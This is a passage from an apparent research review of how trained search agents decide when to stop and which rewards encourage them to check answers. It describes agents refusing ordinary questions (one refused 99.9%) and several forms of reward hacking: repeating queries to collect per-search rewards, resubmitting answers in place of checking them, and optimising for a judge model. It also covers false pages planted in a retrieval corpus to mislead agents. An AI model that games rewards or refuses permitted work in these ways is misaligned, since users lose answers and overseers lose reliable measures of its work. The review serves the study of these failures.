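| Untrained | 63.1% | 3.0% | 0.329 |
| Few-shot | 51.1% | 2.4% | 0.317 |
| DeepResearcher | 46.1% | 4.8% | 0.309 |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 4.7% | 0.305 |
| ASearcher | 34.3% | 4.4% | 0.302 |
| Search-R1 | 22.6% | 18.7% | 0.319 |
| All four trained agents | 35.3% | 8.5% | 0.309 |

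After training on final answers, agents answered without good evidence less often. The rate fell from 63.1% to 35.3% (first column), and every trained agent had a lower rate than both versions of the untrained model. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that such training teaches agents to stop early, which should have raised the rate. The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% of the time when they answered with none.

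Part of the improvement may come from rollouts that never produced an answer, since those can't count as answering too soon. Search-R1 has the lowest rate of answering too soon (first column) and by far the highest rate of failing to answer after reaching good evidence (second column). Shao and colleagues call the second behavior "overcautious abstention", but Search-R1's usual prompt doesn't offer the option to abstain. Some of its rollouts also run out of searches, so part of this apparent caution may come from rollouts being cut off. The other three trained agents failed to answer after reaching good evidence only slightly more often than the untrained model, so missing answers are unlikely to explain most of their gains.

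### What SeekBench counts as good evidence

The labels have a limitation that matters more for the stopping problem. GPT-4.1-mini saw the search query and its results, and judged whether the results were likely to answer that query, not whether they settled the original question. If an agent searches for Flannery's employer and finds Hearst, it has good evidence by this definition, even though it still doesn't know the year. This may be one reason agents with good evidence were right less than a third of the time.

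A false page can also be clear and sufficient. The planted pages about Hearst all give 1890 and don't contradict each other, so the results of Search-R1's single search on that question would probably count as good evidence. SeekBench therefore shows that trained agents more often wait until they have found something that looks like an answer, but not that they check it.

The calibration error goes further and treats checking as a mistake. It compares the agent with an ideal policy that answers whenever the evidence is good and never otherwise. For one trace, it is

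$$\sum_{k=0}^{2} P(E=k)\,\bigl|P(\text{answer} \mid E=k) - \pi^*(k)\bigr|,$$

where $\pi^*(k)$ is 1 for good evidence and 0 for anything less. Take a rollout like B, in which all three searches return good evidence, and count one decision after each search. The agent answers at one of three decisions when the ideal policy would have answered at all of them, so its error is $|1/3 - 1| = 2/3$. Now take an agent that searches three times, finds only partial evidence and guesses. It answers at one of three decisions when it should never have answered, so its error is $1/3$. By this measure, the guesser is better calibrated than the agent that checked.

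This helps explain why the calibration error fell only from 0.329 to 0.309 while answers without good evidence became much rarer. Search-R1 answered at only 8.5% of the points where its evidence was good, and ASearcher at 19.3%. Each point where an agent had good evidence but didn't answer adds to the error, whether the agent was looking for a missing fact, repeating a query or checking its answer.

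One published trace shows how hard it is to judge whether a search was unnecessary. A ReSearch agent was asked who won the first *Celebrity Big Brother* on Channel 5. It retrieved a page saying that Jack Dee won the first series in 2001, but then wrote that it needed to clarify which series the question meant, and kept searching before it answered "Jack Dee". The agent was right to check, because the 2001 series ran on other channels and Channel 5 didn't show the programme until 2011. Shao and colleagues nonetheless describe these searches as unnecessary and the reasoning as ungrounded. The agent's final answer matched the reference but was probably wrong.

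Shao and colleagues also measured the share of reasoning steps whose factual claims were all supported by the retrieved passages. The few-shot model scored 27%, higher than every trained agent, and Search-R1 scored 8%. These scores partly reflect how much an agent writes about its plans, because a step that only makes a plan counts as unsupported. Still, an agent can get better at waiting for evidence without explaining any better how that evidence supports its answer.

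*DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that write software documentation, cites SeekBench for a much higher figure, saying that trained agents answered before gathering sufficient evidence in 76.5% of trajectories. The number comes from an appendix to the 2025 version of the SeekBench paper, which analyses when agents answer but doesn't explain how the figure was calculated. The abstract of the ICLR version includes neither this figure nor the 35.3%.

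The 35.3% and 76.5% figures can't both be shares of all rollouts. An answer ends the rollout, so an agent that answers before reaching good evidence never reaches it, and the two figures should then be equal. They would be consistent if the 76.5% referred only to rollouts that never reached good evidence, which would have to make up about 46% of the total. That is a guess, and the 35.3% is the safer figure because Shao and colleagues define it.

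### Stopping because the conversation is long

An agent's stopping rule may depend little on evidence. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) studied this in simulated medical interviews. After each exchange between doctor and patient, a 3-billion-parameter model decided whether to continue or stop. When it stopped, a separate model gave a diagnosis from the conversation so far.

The deciding model first learned to imitate ordinary examples labelled "continue" or "stop". In the three plotted conversations, it became more likely to stop as the interview got longer, apparently regardless of what the patient had said.

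They then trained it on pairs of nearly identical interviews. One ended with an exchange that raised the rate of correct diagnoses by at least 50%, and its label was "stop". In the other, they replaced that last exchange with one that left the success rate below 30%, and its label was "continue". Both interviews had the same length, so the model couldn't use length to tell them apart. Its readiness to stop now jumped at the points where the decisive fact appeared. On 102 test interviews made in the same way, it chose correctly 84.9% of the time, compared with 56.7% before training. (A version that also learned to write out its reasons scored only 66.3% on this test, although its stopping decisions were steadier from one exchange to the next.)

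The flawed rule in these interviews came from imitation, but a web search agent could learn a similar one from an answer-match reward. If nearly all its training questions take two searches, always answering after two searches scores about as well as answering once the evidence is there. Counting searches wouldn't distinguish the two rules, because both produce the same average. They lead to different behavior only when a question needs more searches than usual or the second search returns something false.

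Stopping a search too soon doesn't always make a rollout short either. Liu, Silva and colleagues found that in 30.1% of 1,267 attempts to update software documentation, the agent stopped looking after it found the first plausible page to edit. They found no clear relationship between such causes of failure and rollout length in turns or tokens. An agent can stop investigating early and then spend a long time writing and revising. Their agents worked on local files without web access, so the 30.1% doesn't measure how often web agents do this.

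### Searches after the first candidate

A better measure starts counting when the agent first has a candidate answer. *FORT-Searcher* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a similar measure to assess how hard training questions are, recording when the right answer first appeared in either the search results or the agent's own text. On questions from the OpenSeeker dataset, successful rollouts averaged 50.2 retrieval calls, but the answer first appeared in round 2.5 on average. In 20% of these rollouts, the agent named the right answer before it appeared in any retrieved page, which suggests that the agent remembered or guessed it.

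Most of those 50 calls therefore came after the answer had appeared, though one round can hold several calls and the agent may not have noticed the answer at first. Deng and colleagues also tracked only right answers in successful rollouts. To study stopping, one would start the count at the first answer the agent treats as a candidate, right or wrong. In the original Flannery rollout, that answer is 1890.

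After that point, some searches look for missing facts, some repeat old queries, and some could disprove the candidate, as the late searches in *KARL* show. Only the last group counts as corroboration. In SeekBench, repeating a query also barely helped agents with poor evidence recover. They recovered fastest when they refined a query or followed up on a result.

### Independent sources seen

The second measure counts how many independent sources the agent's evidence comes from when it stops. A source that contradicts the candidate answer should count too, because an agent that read both sides and chose wrongly has a different problem from one that read only the first page.

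This measure shows what an agent has seen, which may differ from what it used. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on collections of short synthetic documents and found that opening counter-evidence more often doesn't necessarily make answers more accurate. The study also notes that titles and snippets can reveal what a document says before the agent opens it, so a count of opened pages can miss some of what the agent knew. Evaluators should therefore also record whether the agent's answer or reasoning changed after it read a conflicting source.

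### Conditions still unverified at the stop

For a question with several clues, one can list the conditions the answer must meet and check which ones the agent has tested. A condition is unverified if the agent has found no evidence for it beyond the page that suggested the answer. When the agent stops, both conditions are unverified in rollout A and both are verified in rollout B.

An agent can reasonably stop with a condition unverified if only one answer fits the clues it has checked. Deng and colleagues call such a set of clues "identifying", and a few of a question's clues can be enough to form one. When KARL accepted Sasquatch Books without finding the *Star Wars* name, the other clues may already have ruled out every other publisher. The number of unverified conditions is most informative when several candidates still fit the verified ones.

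The three measures so far, together with a test on a false first page, separate the invented rollouts:

| Measure | Rollout A | Rollout B |
|---|---|---|
| Searches after the first candidate | 2 | 2 |
| Of these, searches that could have refuted it | 0 | 2 |
| Independent sources seen | 1 | 3 |
| Unverified conditions at the stop | 2 | 0 |
| Answer if the first page had said 1890 | 1890 | 1887 |

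### Change in stopping when a false claim is planted

The last row of the table points to the most direct test of whether training makes an agent stop at the first plausible answer. Run the same questions on a clean collection and on one where the agent is likely to meet a false claim first. Let $u$ be the share of rollouts in which the agent answers before it has read the primary evidence. Then measure how much the false claim raises $u$, before and after training:

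$$(u_{\text{planted}} - u_{\text{clean}})_{\text{after}} - (u_{\text{planted}} - u_{\text{clean}})_{\text{before}}.$$

A positive result means training has made the agent's stopping more sensitive to the false claim. Each model is compared with itself on the same questions, so memory and question difficulty matter less than they would in a comparison of raw counts. Rollouts that were cut off need to be counted separately.

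Planting a true claim in a third copy of the collection also helps. An agent that stops at any passage containing an answer will stop just as early for the true claim as for the false one, as Search-R1 did with eight copies. If the agent stops early only for the false claim, the cause is something else, such as the false claim happening to match the answer the agent would have given without searching.

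*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* suggests that the initial order of the evidence affects final answers more when agents search for themselves than when they receive all the evidence at once. A test that gives the agent both documents together could therefore miss this effect.

Yang and colleagues come close to this comparison in measuring evidence reach, but they compare one copy of a false claim with eight instead of a clean collection with a planted one. Going from one copy to eight raised the share of rollouts that missed the primary evidence by 33 percentage points in the untrained model and by 41 points in the agent trained on exact match. The trained agent still reached the evidence more often than the untrained model in both conditions.

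## Rewards and training methods that pay for checking

A developer who wants an agent to check its answers has to reward something besides a match with the reference answer. Software must be able to compute the reward for every rollout, so developers use proxies for checking, such as a passage in the search results, a refusal, the number of queries or another model's verdict. An agent can often earn these rewards without checking anything.

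### Full credit only for answers with evidence

Yang and colleagues trained EchoSpec on 3,968 multi-hop questions. For each question, they already knew which passage states the answer and which "bridge" articles lead to it. For many rollouts, they altered the document collection by adding copies of a true or false claim, editing the answer passage to give a different answer, or deleting that passage.

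The first stage of training used demonstrations from a model with 32 billion parameters. It solved the questions with a note in its prompt that listed the articles to find and included an instruction to search until it had confirmed the answer. Without the note, this model deferred on 63% of questions with eight false copies, so it couldn't have demonstrated the skill unaided. Yang and colleagues kept a rollout if the model retrieved the key passage and answered correctly, or if they had deleted the passage and the model abstained after at least three searches. They dropped rollouts that mentioned the note or included a search for an article before its name had appeared in the question or a search result. Then they removed the note and trained the 7-billion-parameter model to imitate the remaining 3,582 rollouts.

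The second stage was reinforcement learning with a new reward. A right answer scores 1 if the rollout retrieved the key passage and 0.25 if it didn't. Abstaining scores 1 when the evidence is missing and 0 when it exists, and a wrong answer scores -0.1. The agent also gets a bonus of 0.3 for retrieving the key passage and up to 0.15 for retrieving the bridge articles, whatever it answers. The table applies these rules to possible rollouts on the Flannery question, where the article on Flannery is the bridge and the one on Hearst states the year.

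| Rollout | Exact match | EchoSpec reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the false copies, answers 1890 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Sees only the false copies, abstains | 0 | 0 |
| Sees only the false copies, guesses 1887 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Retrieves both articles, answers 1890 anyway | 0 | 0.35 |
| Retrieves both articles, answers 1887 | 1 | 1.45 |
| Does the same, then confirms 1887 in an independent biography | 1 | 1.45 |

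Under this reward, an agent that guesses 1887 correctly scores 1.2 points less than one that read it in the Hearst article. But the software checks only which passages the search tool returned. An agent that retrieves both articles and then accepts the answer in the copies still scores higher than the lucky guesser, and an agent that confirms 1887 in a second source gets nothing extra. The agent is rewarded for retrieving one passage that the researchers marked in advance, and most questions on the open web have no marked passage.

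### What the demonstrations contributed

With eight false copies, EchoSpec deferred on 28.9% of questions, compared with 67.7% for the agent trained on exact match. Yang and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the method to see where the gain came from.

| Version | Deference, 8 copies | Accuracy, 8 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 28.9% | 16.7% |
| No penalty for wrong answers | 29.3% | 19.5% |
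| No evidence condition (every right answer scores 1) | 31.1% | 16.9% |
| No bonus for reaching evidence | 29.1% | 15.8% |
| Demonstrations only, no reinforcement learning | 47.2% | 13.9% |
| Demonstrations by the 7B model instead of the 32B model | 51.5% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only, no demonstrations | 69.4% | 5.2% |

Without demonstrations, the new reward did no better than exact match. After the same reinforcement learning, deference was 23 points higher with demonstrations from the smaller model than with demonstrations from the larger one. Removing the penalty, the evidence condition or the bonus changed the result by no more than the variation between random seeds, about 4.5 points. Each of those three versions was run only once, and all three scored slightly below the 32.4% that the full method reached with the same seed.

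The evidence condition helped when an agent could get the right answer from copies. With eight true copies in the collection, the full method reached the key passage in 31.3% of rollouts, compared with 26.3% without the condition.

Yang and colleagues never trained an agent on the demonstrations and then on plain exact match, which would be the most informative comparison for answer-match rewards. The three parts of the reward may substitute for each other, so that removing one changes little while removing all three would change a lot. Or the agent may learn to check almost entirely from the demonstrations, in which case exact match might preserve the habit.

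EchoSpec still reached the key passage in only 25.8% of rollouts with eight false copies. Its resistance depends partly on which model wrote the false pages. It deferred on 19.0% of questions when the planted pages came from Qwen3-32B, which had also written the false pages used in training, and on 38.8% when they came from Phi-4. It found the evidence at almost the same rate in both cases. The gap came mostly from rollouts that missed the evidence, where it abstained half as often on Phi-4's pages. The two test sets contain different questions, which may explain part of the gap, but the agent seems to have learned to distrust Qwen3-32B's writing as well as to look for sources.

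The extra caution lowers scores on ordinary questions. EchoSpec averaged 34.9% exact match across seven standard question sets, compared with 38.4% for Search-R1, because it often abstained. It was right on 47.1% of the questions it answered. It was still poor at distinguishing when to abstain, declining 37.6% of questions whose evidence was gone and 27.8% of those whose evidence was intact.

### Demonstrations of catching a mistake

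He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WebSeer*, built demonstrations in which a model checks its own answer. The model first answered a question using web search, a page reader and a tool for running code. The same model, given a different prompt, then used those tools to judge whether the answer was right. The researchers kept a judgement only if it agreed with the reference answer. When the model correctly rejected its answer, it tried again with the failed attempt still in its context.

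In the reinforcement learning that followed, the agent could submit up to 20 answers to a question and received a token-F1 score after each one. The reward was this score multiplied by a discount for every submission, so a correct first answer earned the most.

| 14-billion-parameter model | HotpotQA accuracy | Tool calls | SimpleQA accuracy | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.9% | 3.6 | 65.4% | 3.8 |
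| After demonstrations | 68.8% | 13.4 | 76.2% | 10.8 |
| Then reinforcement learning, one submission | 67.3% | 7.4 | 76.0% | 6.2 |
| Then reinforcement learning, several submissions | 70.9% | 7.9 | 78.9% | 8.6 |

The demonstrations roughly tripled the number of tool calls, and reinforcement learning then reduced it while accuracy held or rose. He et al. note that the final agent rarely made fewer than five calls on HotpotQA, although the reward didn't penalize making too few. They take this as a sign that training reinforced verification, but they didn't count how many calls verified anything, and the total includes opening pages and running code. Smaller models learned to make more calls without becoming more accurate. After the demonstrations, a 7-billion-parameter model went from 3.0 tool calls to 9.2 on HotpotQA, and its accuracy fell from 52.0% to 46.1%.

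Letting the agent resubmit also gives it a way around checking, because submitting an answer is itself a perfect check during training. Take the earlier illustrative case, in which a candidate is 90% likely to be right, a search detects 80% of errors, and the agent can repair 60% of the errors it knows about. Assume a discount of 0.9 per submission. An agent that searches before its only submission earns

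$$0.9\,(0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.48) \approx 0.853.$$

An agent that submits at once, and searches only if the software says it was wrong, earns

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.9^2 \times 0.1 \times 0.6 \approx 0.859.$$

The guess earns a slightly higher reward, but in deployment nobody tells the agent its score. In their tests, He and colleagues allowed only one answer, and the agent trained with several submissions still did better, so any habit of guessing didn't outweigh the method's benefits.

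### Rewards for declining to answer

AWA-RL, the method introduced in *To Answer or to Abstain*, pays 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and an amount in between for abstaining that depends on the question. An earlier agent that never abstains first attempts each training question, which gives an estimate $p_0$ of how often it succeeds, with a minimum of 0.05. The reward for abstaining then starts from

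$$1 - p_0^{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. At the best setting, $\gamma = 0.2$, abstaining earns 0.45 on a question the earlier agent almost never got right, 0.13 on one it got right half the time, and 0.02 on one it got right nine times in ten. The software lowers these amounts if the agents in a batch abstain more than expected and raises them if they abstain less. Answering pays the probability of being right, so the agent should answer only when that probability is higher than the reward for abstaining.

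A fixed reward for abstaining works badly. When the researchers trained a model from scratch with a reward of 0.05 for every abstention, it refused 99.9% of questions and got none right. GRPO's normalisation probably explains why such a small reward had this effect, because it cancels out the reward's size in groups where no rollout is right. Abstaining is also the easiest behaviour to learn, because it takes no searching.

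AWA-RL avoided the collapse. After training on 5,000 demonstrations before reinforcement learning, the agent abstained on 19.2% of questions, averaged over three multi-hop sets. Compared with an agent that received no reward for abstaining, it gave about 157 fewer wrong answers and 23 fewer right ones per 1,000 questions. Accuracy on answered questions rose from 55.9% to 66.2%.

Rewarding abstention can make a check worthwhile, but the size of the reward depends on how hard the question was for an earlier agent, not on the evidence in the rollout. An agent that abstains after five careful searches gets the same reward as one that abstains immediately on the same question.

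It also gives little protection against a false answer that looks well supported. Yang and colleagues tested the released AWA-RL agent and found that it deferred on 58.6% of questions with eight copies, the lowest figure among the seven released agents but far above EchoSpec's. On questions with deleted evidence, it never abstained. But many of those rollouts ended without a decision to answer. On one of the two test sets, 59.6% ended when the agent asked for a fifth tool call, over the limit of four. When Yang and colleagues raised the limit to eight, the agent still abstained on less than 1% of these questions.

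The two studies also disagree about how this agent behaves on ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues found that it abstained on about 1% or fewer, while the original study reported 19.2%. The released agent, or the way Yang and colleagues ran it, may differ from what the original study tested, so the 58.6% figure is better evidence about that agent than about rewards for abstention in general.

### Rewards for searching more

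An obvious remedy for an agent that stops too early is to reward it for continuing to search. ReZero rewards an agent for trying again after a failed search, and Pangu DeepDiver rewards one for searching more intensively when it encounters ambiguity.

Both attach a condition to the reward, because a fixed reward per search is easy to exploit. Suppose each search earns 0.05 points and the limit is ten searches. An agent that sends the same Flannery query ten times earns 0.5 points and still has only the planted pages. Rewarding searches only when the final answer is right would give a failing agent nothing for them, but an agent that knew the answer after one search would still gain by sending nine more queries before answering. Rewarding only new pages is better, but eight paraphrases of one claim would all count as new.

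An agent can earn a reward for retrying by making a bad first query. A reward for resolving ambiguity has little effect when the false pages all agree, as they do about 1890.

An agent can search repeatedly and ignore the results, and its exact-match score won't show this. *Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined a version of Search-R1 trained with an extra reward for correct formatting. This agent tended to search until it reached the limit and had to answer, often writing the next query without considering the results of the last one. On Natural Questions, a judge model rated only 24.1% of its reasoning as grounded in the results it had just received, compared with 68.5% for ordinary Search-R1. The two agents' exact-match scores were almost the same, at 48.8% and 48.0%.

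### Rewards for finding the answer in a page

A reward can instead depend on what the searches return. In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained an agent first to find pages and then to answer. In the first stage, a rollout scored 1 if the reference answer appeared anywhere in the retrieved text, regardless of what the agent answered. The second stage used exact match alone.

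They designed this method, DeSA, after looking at how agents trained only on exact match searched. In 23.4% of rollouts, their 3-billion-parameter agent didn't search, repeated a query, or sent a malformed one. After training with DeSA, it did so in 7.0%. It also retrieved text containing the answer in 64.5% of rollouts, up from 59.5%. Its average exact match over seven question sets was 36.3%, compared with 33.6% for Search-R1. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average was 41.8%, compared with 39.6%.

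Training on the first-stage reward for too long made the agent worse at answering. After about 50 updates, its exact-match score dropped abruptly while its retrieval score kept improving. It had learned to collect pages but was losing the ability to answer, which this reward didn't require. Switching to an exact-match reward just before the drop worked best. When the switch came at 100 or 200 updates, the agent needed much more training to recover.

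The reward is also easy to earn by accident, because any page containing "1887" counts, even if it gives the year for some other event. Once one page contains the answer, a second source doesn't increase the reward. Wang, Wei and colleagues also tried basing the reward on the proportion of retrieved documents that contained the answer. This would favour collecting copies of a true claim, even though copies don't corroborate it. It would also discourage the search for Flannery's employer, because an article that names Hearst might not mention 1887. Average exact match with this reward was 35.4%, slightly lower than with the simpler version.

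### Rewards for reasoning that follows the evidence

Xu, Wu and colleagues reward an agent for using what it finds. Their method, VERITAS, keeps exact match as the main reward and adds two small terms. The first (weight 0.05) depends on whether a judge model considers the agent's reasoning consistent with the results it has just read. The second (weight 0.02) depends on whether the final answer appears in the reasoning just before it. The judge, a 14-billion-parameter model they trained on 24,000 labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with one of the researchers on 91 of 100 examples.

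The first term produced most of the improvement. With that term alone, average exact match rose from 43.1% to 44.7%, and the share of reasoning that the judge rated as grounded rose from 60.8% to 69.7%. The same judge supplied the reward and measured the result, so the second gain may partly reflect the agent learning to score well with that judge. They added the term only after the agent had trained on exact match for a full pass through the questions. When they applied it from the start, grounded reasoning reached 76.6%, but exact match stayed at 43.3%. They regard this as a form of reward hacking, in which the agent optimises for looking faithful and explores fewer ways of solving the question.

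An agent can base its reasoning on the pages it retrieved without checking whether they are right. If it reads the planted pages, writes that they give 1890, and answers 1890, VERITAS would reward the reasoning and withhold only the points for exact match. VERITAS could help in the rollouts where an agent retrieves the true article and ignores it, but its judge doesn't assess whether the agent should have looked further.

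Their results also suggest that finding evidence and using it are separate skills. Wang, Wei and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter DeSA agent specifically to retrieve the answer, but in the same evaluation its reasoning was grounded only 25.5% of the time on Natural Questions, compared with 68.5% for Search-R1. The two agents started from different versions of the model and used different training algorithms, so the reward may not explain the gap.

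A rubric, which is a written list of criteria that a grader applies to an answer, can require more than either of these rewards. Developers have used rubrics to train agents such as DR Tulu that write long reports. One criterion could be that each important claim has support from two sources of separate origin, which would reward corroboration directly. This is hard to grade because an agent can add a second citation that repeats the first or doesn't support the claim. To catch this, the grader would have to open the pages and trace each claim to its evidence root, which is slow and expensive for every rollout in training.

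### A separate verifier that decides when to stop

*HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) takes the stopping decision away from the agent. Before the search begins, a language model writes the claims that the evidence must support, one for each hop. For the Flannery question, these might be that Flannery was an architect for a certain person and that this person entered publishing in a certain year. After each search, a small verifier compares every claim with the new sentences and labels each pair as a match, a partial match or no match. The agent stops when every claim has a match.

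The verifier is a 3-billion-parameter model that Roh and Han trained on labels built from HotpotQA. It scored 0.93 out of 1 on held-out examples and 0.94 on a second question set without further training. They attached it to two agents prompted to break questions into parts. Neither agent had been trained to search with reinforcement learning. Each question came with a small pool of relevant and irrelevant paragraphs, and the limit was eight searches.

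| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B agent: average searches without the verifier | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Reduction with claims written from the question alone | 18% | 17% | 2% |
| Reduction with claims taken from the benchmark's annotations | 45% | 37% | 20% |
| 7B agent: stopped before every claim had a match | 51% | 64% | 79% |
| Gain in exact match from making it continue on those questions, claims taken from annotations | +8.2 points | +2.7 points | +4.3 points |
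| The same, claims written from the question alone | +7.1 points | +2.8 points | +3.6 points |

The smaller agent usually searched until it hit the limit, and the verifier reduced its searches with little effect on exact match. The larger agent tended to stop too early. On the 511 HotpotQA questions where it stopped with a claim unmatched, making it continue until the verifier's check passed raised exact match from 16.2% to 32.3%. Using all eight searches gave 31.1%, so the extra searches didn't help. An answer-match reward for searching can't have caused the larger agent's early stopping, because it never received one.

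The verifier can also show users which answers have support. When Roh and Han replaced the small pools with all of Wikipedia, the verifier found a match for every claim on only 6.4% of HotpotQA questions. Exact match on those questions was 39.1%, compared with 10.9% overall. This test used claims from the annotations, which a deployed agent wouldn't have.

A false page could easily fool this verifier. One planted page in the Flannery case says that Flannery worked for Hearst, "who entered the publishing business in 1890". Claims written from the question alone can't contain the right year, so this sentence would probably match both claims, and the agent would stop after one search. The verifier also keeps the strongest label it has given each claim, so later evidence can't cancel a match. Roh and Han didn't test it on false pages. As designed, it checks that the agent has found something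 for every hop, which prevents some guesses, but it doesn't check whether what the agent found is true.

### Charging for searches

Some developers are more concerned about waste and penalize searches that the agent didn't need. *AutoSearch* (Sun, Chong and colleagues, 2026) has the agent give a provisional answer after every search during training. It treats the first search that leads to an exact match as the point where the agent could have stopped, and deducts 0.1 for each later search. Searches up to that point earn a reward, which is larger if the agent gets there sooner, with 0.35 for a single search or 0.15 each for two. The method also rewards improvements in the provisional answer and deducts 0.05 for retrieving the same information again.

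Over six question sets, the 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 1.27 searches per question and 48.0% exact match. A Search-R1 agent built on the same model averaged 2.36 searches and 46.8%. When Sun and colleagues removed the terms that depend on the stopping point, a 3-billion-parameter agent made 3.28 searches per question instead of 1.36. The roughly two extra searches did not improve exact match, which was a point lower.

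Like other measures of over-search, that standard counts confirming checks as waste, and the penalty treats them almost like repeated queries. If an agent guesses 1887 after one search, looking up Hearst lowers its reward by 0.1. On Natural Questions, the 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 1.05 searches. If it always searched at least once, it ran a second search on at most 5% of questions, so it could rarely have used another search to check an answer.

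Whether a charge removes waste or checks depends on how likely the search is to correct an answer. Let $p$ be the probability that the candidate is right, $q$ the probability that the search repairs a wrong one, and $\kappa$ the charge, which applies only if the candidate was already right. Leaving out the other reward terms, the search is worth making if

$$(1-p)\,q > \kappa\,p.$$

A repeated query has a $q$ of about zero, so even a tiny charge discourages it. For a real check with the earlier repair rate of 0.48, a charge of 0.1 makes stopping better once the candidate is more than 83% likely to be right. With a charge of 0.01, the break-even point is 98%. (The terms that Sun and colleagues add for improving an answer would raise both figures.)

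On clean training questions, first answers are usually right, so a penalty of 0.1 removes nearly all checks along with the repeated searches, and accuracy on similar test questions barely falls. Accuracy suffers only where first answers are less reliable, such as when someone has planted a false page, and by then the agent has learned to stop without checking. A developer can avoid some of this by penalizing only repeated queries and pages, so the agent can search for an independent source without penalty. The training questions also have to include some whose first plausible answer is false.
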